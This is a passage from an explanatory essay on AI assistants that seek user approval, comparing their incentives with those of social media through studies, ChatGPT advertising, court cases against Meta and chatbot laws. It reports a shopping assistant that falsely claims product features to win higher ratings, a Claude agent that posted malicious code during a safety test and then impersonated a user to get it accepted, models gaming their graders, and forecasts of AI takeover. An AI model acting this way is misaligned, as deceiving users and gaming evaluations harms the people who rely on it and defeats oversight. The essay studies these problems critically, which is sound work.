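### Predicting regret

The same abilities could also help users. An assistant that can predict which answer someone will like can try to predict which one they will regret. It can ask what they hope to achieve, explain the drawbacks of its advice, and follow written principles even when doing so might lower its rating.

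In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way of training an assistant to avoid regret. In their main task, a customer must ask a shopping assistant about products whose features are hidden. When the researchers trained the assistant on simulated customers' immediate ratings, it began claiming that products had features they lacked. The customers' satisfaction rose during training while their real benefit fell.

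In the alternative method, a model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation. Even an imperfect simulation can help, because it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant therefore can't improve its score by making the customer too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained in one of the two ways. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirements and rated the assistant again.

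| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those couldn't have told which assistant was misleading its customers.

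This is encouraging, but a buyer soon finds out whether a television has the promised resolution. Loneliness or a lost skill may take a year to appear and would be much harder to simulate. If the simulation left out the user's friends, training on it would repeat the omission in the ten-hour example.

The evidence on written principles is mixed. Anthropic trained Claude on answers graded against such principles, which may have helped halve sycophancy in its relationship guidance. Williams and colleagues gave one of their filters a set of written principles, but it wasn't clearly better than the other filters.

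Good behaviour can also fail to carry over from one situation to another. Williams and colleagues tried mixing general safety examples into the therapist's training, making them up to three-quarters of the data. The assistant then did better on general safety tests but still encouraged susceptible patients almost as much as before. The shopping assistant's results were more hopeful. After training on shopping alone, it also made fewer false statements on unrelated tests, where its accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50. Developers therefore have to check how far each kind of training spreads, and a general test may not include the situations where it fails.

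Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, thinks better training signals will help only for a while. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that training rewards models for high scores, not for helping people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). As models become more capable, they are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test, then posed as another user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it.

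Christiano sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means AI systems pursuing goals that people are powerless to stop. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview, reports that he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

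This is one expert's forecast about a far greater danger than flattery, and the agent in his example was trying to complete a task rather than please its user. But in both cases, a grader has to recognize a bad answer that a capable model has made look good, so graders have to improve along with the models they judge.

### Harm that users don't report

Much of the evidence that social media hurt people comes from users' own reports of regret and low mood. An assistant that was very good at winning approval might leave no such evidence. Someone who believed its flattery, or had lost interest in whatever the assistant replaced, could feel fine and regret nothing. Sharma and colleagues saw a hint of this in the high ratings from users who had apparently adopted false beliefs.

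A critic could easily misuse the argument to dismiss anyone's contentment as a sign of harm, but people who say an assistant has helped them are often right. To test the argument, researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a loss and measure it without relying on how users feel.

Skills are probably the easiest thing to measure first. Researchers could randomly give half of a group an assistant for six months, then ask everyone to write an argument or check a budget without one. If the two groups were equally satisfied with their lives but those who had used the assistant did 0.3 SD worse on the tasks, a trial with about 175 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in performance. Some skills aren't worth keeping, so researchers should ask participants at the start which ones they would mind losing.

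Researchers could assess participants' relationships by asking their friends and partners whether they still hear from the participant as often and feel listened to. Independent observers could also check practical results, such as whether a business plan the assistant praised made money. Some of these observers should be people who don't use the assistant, since those who do might share its mistakes.

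Users could also judge the assistant after time away from it. Before starting, they would write down what they wanted from it and from their lives. After six months of use and a month without it, they would reread some of their old conversations and rate them again. If their ratings fell and their wishes moved back towards what they had first written, the assistant had probably been influencing the standard they judged it by.

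Even if users' wishes stayed the same, researchers would still need to know whether the assistant had affected those wishes, since people's wishes change over six months anyway. They could compare these users with a randomly chosen group who had never had an assistant. That comparison will become harder as schools and employers come to expect everyone to use one.

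## Do AI companies face the same incentives, and do the remedies carry over?

Social media companies sell advertisements, so they earn more when people stay longer. AI companies earn mostly from subscriptions and business customers, so they have less reason to keep people chatting but just as much reason to please them. The difference is shrinking, because OpenAI now sells advertisements in ChatGPT.

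American courts imposed changes on social media in 2026. The best-known changes limit teenagers' time on the platforms, a remedy that fits AI assistants poorly. No court has ordered better metrics or long-run comparison groups, which would suit assistants well.

### What an extra hour is worth

A company that sells advertisements earns roughly

revenue per user = hours of use × advertisements per hour × price per advertisement

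so every extra hour brings in money. A subscriber pays the same fee however long they stay, and each extra answer costs the company computing power. The company's income depends instead on how long people go on paying:

revenue per subscriber = monthly fee / share of subscribers who cancel each month

ChatGPT Go, a low-cost plan, is $8 a month in the United States, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. If 5% of subscribers canceled each month, the average subscriber would stay for 20 months and pay $160. If a more flattering model cut cancellations to 4%, the average subscriber would stay for 25 months and pay $200. So a company that sells subscriptions has much less reason to maximize the time people spend with its model, but it still profits from whatever makes them want to renew.

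Flattery may not lead many subscribers to renew. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people didn't prefer a chatbot that flattered them more than usual, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial partly tired of a warm AI within a month. But a company that found a profitable kind of flattery would have no financial reason to remove it.

In October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, of whom a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to its Plus or Pro plans. OpenAI can earn money from the rest by persuading them to subscribe or by showing them ads.

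### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the idea dystopian, according to The Decoder. Adults on the free version and the Go plan see the ads, but free users can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads are labeled, stay separate from the answers and don't influence them, and advertisers can't read conversations. During the test, OpenAI also kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from subjects such as mental health and politics.

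By the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported that Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter, which makes Meta's advertising business more than 200 times as large. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott, quoted by AskFuzz, thinks OpenAI is falling well short of its $2.5 billion target for 2026. By October, OpenAI had expanded advertising to 89 countries and was testing advertisements that appear while people wait for ChatGPT to respond, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026).

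EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes ChatGPT's answers and another picks the advertisements. The second system uses a language model to interpret the conversation and propose suitable products. This separation should make it hard for a mattress company to buy a favourable answer about mattresses. But OpenAI still has an incentive to bring people back more often, since each conversation is another chance to show them an ad.

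OpenAI's incentive may still differ from Facebook's. In most ChatGPT ad campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Five minutes choosing a sofa could therefore be worth more to OpenAI than an hour of idle chat, and the company might be tempted to steer people towards shopping more than towards long conversations.

Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over the advertisements, expected the company to loosen its rules over time. OpenAI says it has kept the main rule, that advertisers can't influence answers, but its approach to targeting has changed more. In February it promised guardrails against narrow targeting, and in August it listed "custom audiences" among its new features for advertisers. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with people inside ChatGPT. These are the kind of gradual changes Hitzig expected, though none of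 them breaks a promise outright.

### Stated targets and reported ones

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI argued that its goals matched its users' because people would subscribe if ChatGPT really helped them. It added break reminders for long sessions and said it had changed how it used feedback after withdrawing its flattering model. It has also pledged that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", but PPC Land doubts it will keep that promise when it has quarterly revenue targets to meet.

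Press reports from late 2025 describe two goals that that pledge doesn't rule out. The New York Times reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had set staff a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT by making better use of signals from users. OpenAI could pursue both goals without trying to increase the minutes people spend on ChatGPT, even though daily use is a form of engagement and users' signals include their approval. But a better product would also gain daily users, so the goals alone don't show that OpenAI was willing to flatter people to reach them.

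Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertising. It argued that even ads separate from Claude's answers would give it a reason to maximize how long people stayed and how often they returned, which can conflict with helping them. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and subscribers, so the promise cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. The promise was also useful marketing, because OpenAI was about to introduce ads. It addresses only the pressure from advertising, and Anthropic still needs customers to renew.

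### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

A woman known in court as K.G.M., now 20, sued over an addiction to Instagram and YouTube that she said had begun in childhood and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

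The jurors answered yes-or-no questions on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube. They found that the company's negligent design or operation was "a substantial factor" in harming K.G.M., and that its failure to warn of the danger was too. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause.

Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff's lawyers therefore challenged the platforms' design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, and the court repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial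 in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July. The case was the first of more than 20 test trials, whose results will influence thousands of similar suits.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta misled people about its platforms' risks. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that the platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. He also capped use by under-18s at 90 hours a month, about three hours a day.

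The state had also wanted Meta to remove infinite scroll and autoplay, but Biedscheid declined to order this and left the decision to lawmakers. One reason, Hendrix (2026) explains in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, was that changing these features at one company could badly damage its ability to compete. Tristan Harris had long made the same argument about competition.

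### The settlement with 47 states

On August 26, 2026, while another trial was under way, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's reading of the documents. The figure of about $18 billion in some reports includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The guaranteed $12.2 billion is about $1.2 billion a year, an amount Meta earns from advertising within two days.

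The new rules for teenagers may cost Meta more than the payments. The table lists the main rules, each next to its nearest equivalent for an AI assistant.

| Rule for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram | Nearest equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day in total unless a parent agrees to more | A limit on companionship, with schoolwork exempt |
| No access between midnight and 6 a.m. | The same, with an exception for someone in distress |
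| Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day | Break reminders, which ChatGPT already has |
| Like counts hidden unless a parent agrees to show them | Less praise from the assistant itself |
| The option of a chronological feed from accounts they follow | The option of an assistant without memory of past conversations |

Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, so a teenager who has used up the allowance on short videos can still watch long ones. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent rules, the limit will fall to an hour on each app and Meta will owe up to $5 billion more. The agreement also provides for new social platforms that become popular with teenagers, but expressly excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots. Teenagers could switch to an AI companion when their time runs out, much as adults who quit Facebook moved to other apps.

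### What the cases prove about harm

The Los Angeles jury decided that two products had probably harmed one person. That finding is compatible with any estimate of the average effect, including zero. People who sue have usually suffered badly, so their cases are weak evidence of how common such harm is. The jurors also considered design as a whole, so their verdict doesn't separate the effects of the ranking algorithm from those of autoplay or notifications.

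New Mexico's $375 million verdict doesn't measure harm. The court asked jurors how many people under 18 would have stayed away from the platforms if they had been properly informed of the alleged risks, so a teenager could count as one of the 75,000 violations without having been harmed.

Biedscheid did make a finding about harm across the state. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he concluded that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of a mental health crisis among teenagers. He relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert witness, who estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media. Ward attributed 21% of affected children's cases to it. Together the two figures imply that

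0.10 / 0.21 ≈ 48%

of all children that age had at least one concern, so the definition must have been broad. Ward used a 2023 survey and adjusted for the other influences it recorded, but couldn't adjust for those it didn't. His estimate also covers all social media, and the judge noted that American teenagers used YouTube and TikTok daily more than Instagram.

The judge also heard Jean Twenge testify that most studies following teenagers over time show social media leading to depression. Researchers still dispute this. The judge had to decide the case on the evidence the parties brought, without waiting for the results of the Bradford trial. The ruling adds no new experiment to the evidence, but a judge who heard both sides found the critics more convincing.

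The settlement does not prove harm, because Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. A company might pay to avoid years of trials even if it expected to win.

Court cases have revealed more about what Meta knew. Witnesses in New Mexico described a 2018 internal report that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use in a given week. Another, from 2023, acknowledged that engagement especially drove the ranking for teenagers. A sign of problematic use isn't a diagnosis, and lawyers choose the documents that help them. Still, these records are better evidence than any outside study could be that Meta noticed a problem and was slow to act.

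### Which remedies fit an assistant

Better metrics are the remedy that carries over most easily. Arvind Narayanan, testifying in New Mexico as an expert on social media algorithms, suggested that Meta could ask users more often what they value, include wellbeing in its goals, and measure value over the long run. An AI developer could do all of this for an assistant, and could also ask users about a piece of advice a month after they received it. Facebook's points for conversation are a reason to be cautious about new metrics.

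Companies could use long-run comparison groups to check whether a new metric had worked, though Narayanan found that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. This would be harder with assistants, because developers replace their models every few months. A group left on an old model would also have a less capable assistant, which could account for any difference between the groups. The developer would instead have to finish training each new model in two versions, one with users' ratings and one without, and keep each person in the same group throughout. The expense would come mainly from training and testing the second version.

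Time limits suit AI assistants less well than social media, because time spent with an assistant is a poor guide to harm. A student might spend two useful hours on chemistry, while a flattering answer about a quarrel can do harm in the ten seconds it takes to read. A limit could also be dangerous if it cut off someone in despair at midnight. Limits make more sense for companion apps, where long conversations are the main activity.

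Whether a control is on by default matters too. The states accused Meta of publicly praising Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder even though very few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment readily set limits when researchers guided them through it. An assistant could similarly ask new users how bluntly they want it to disagree with them, instead of leaving the choice in a settings menu. But people who most enjoy agreement might choose more of it.

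Outside access to data would need a different form for AI companies. The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's records, including raw data and internal messages, but the public will get only summaries. Meta also promised a research foundation with data from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed agreement, so the states may have no way to enforce that promise.

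Outsiders can already test an assistant more easily than a feed. They can send the same messages to many models, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, whereas nobody outside Meta can see what its algorithm shows other people. Real conversations are harder to share, because people confide things to ChatGPT that they would never post. But an auditor could learn a lot from how much weight a developer gives to users' ratings and what its pre-release tests found, without reading any conversations.

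### Suits and laws aimed at chatbots

Section 230 may protect AI companies less than it protects platforms, since an assistant writes its own answers. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

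The suits against OpenAI deal more directly with approval. Adam Raine's parents allege that the company designed GPT-4o to affirm their son's feelings and keep him talking. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says he broke its terms of use. Seven more suits, several of them about adults, followed in November 2025. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If such a suit succeeded, a court would have treated flattery as a design defect. But each plaintiff alleges a death or a serious breakdown. If an assistant makes someone slightly less willing to apologize, or slightly less satisfied with friends, that person has no injury worth taking to court, even if millions of others are affected the same way.

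The New Mexico ruling mentions Meta's chatbots only briefly, when discussing the dangers of sexualized conversations to minors. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, also concentrates on severe harm. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. An early draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage use, but legislators removed that requirement.

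A second California bill came closer to regulating approval-seeking by AI. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might amount to a total ban on minors using such products. Two months later, 42 attorneys general warned AI companies that sycophantic answers could break existing state laws, which also protect adults.

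A direct rule against sycophancy would need an agreed way to measure it, which researchers don't have. A legislature could more easily require developers to publish how much weight users' ratings carry in training and how people fared in long-run comparisons.
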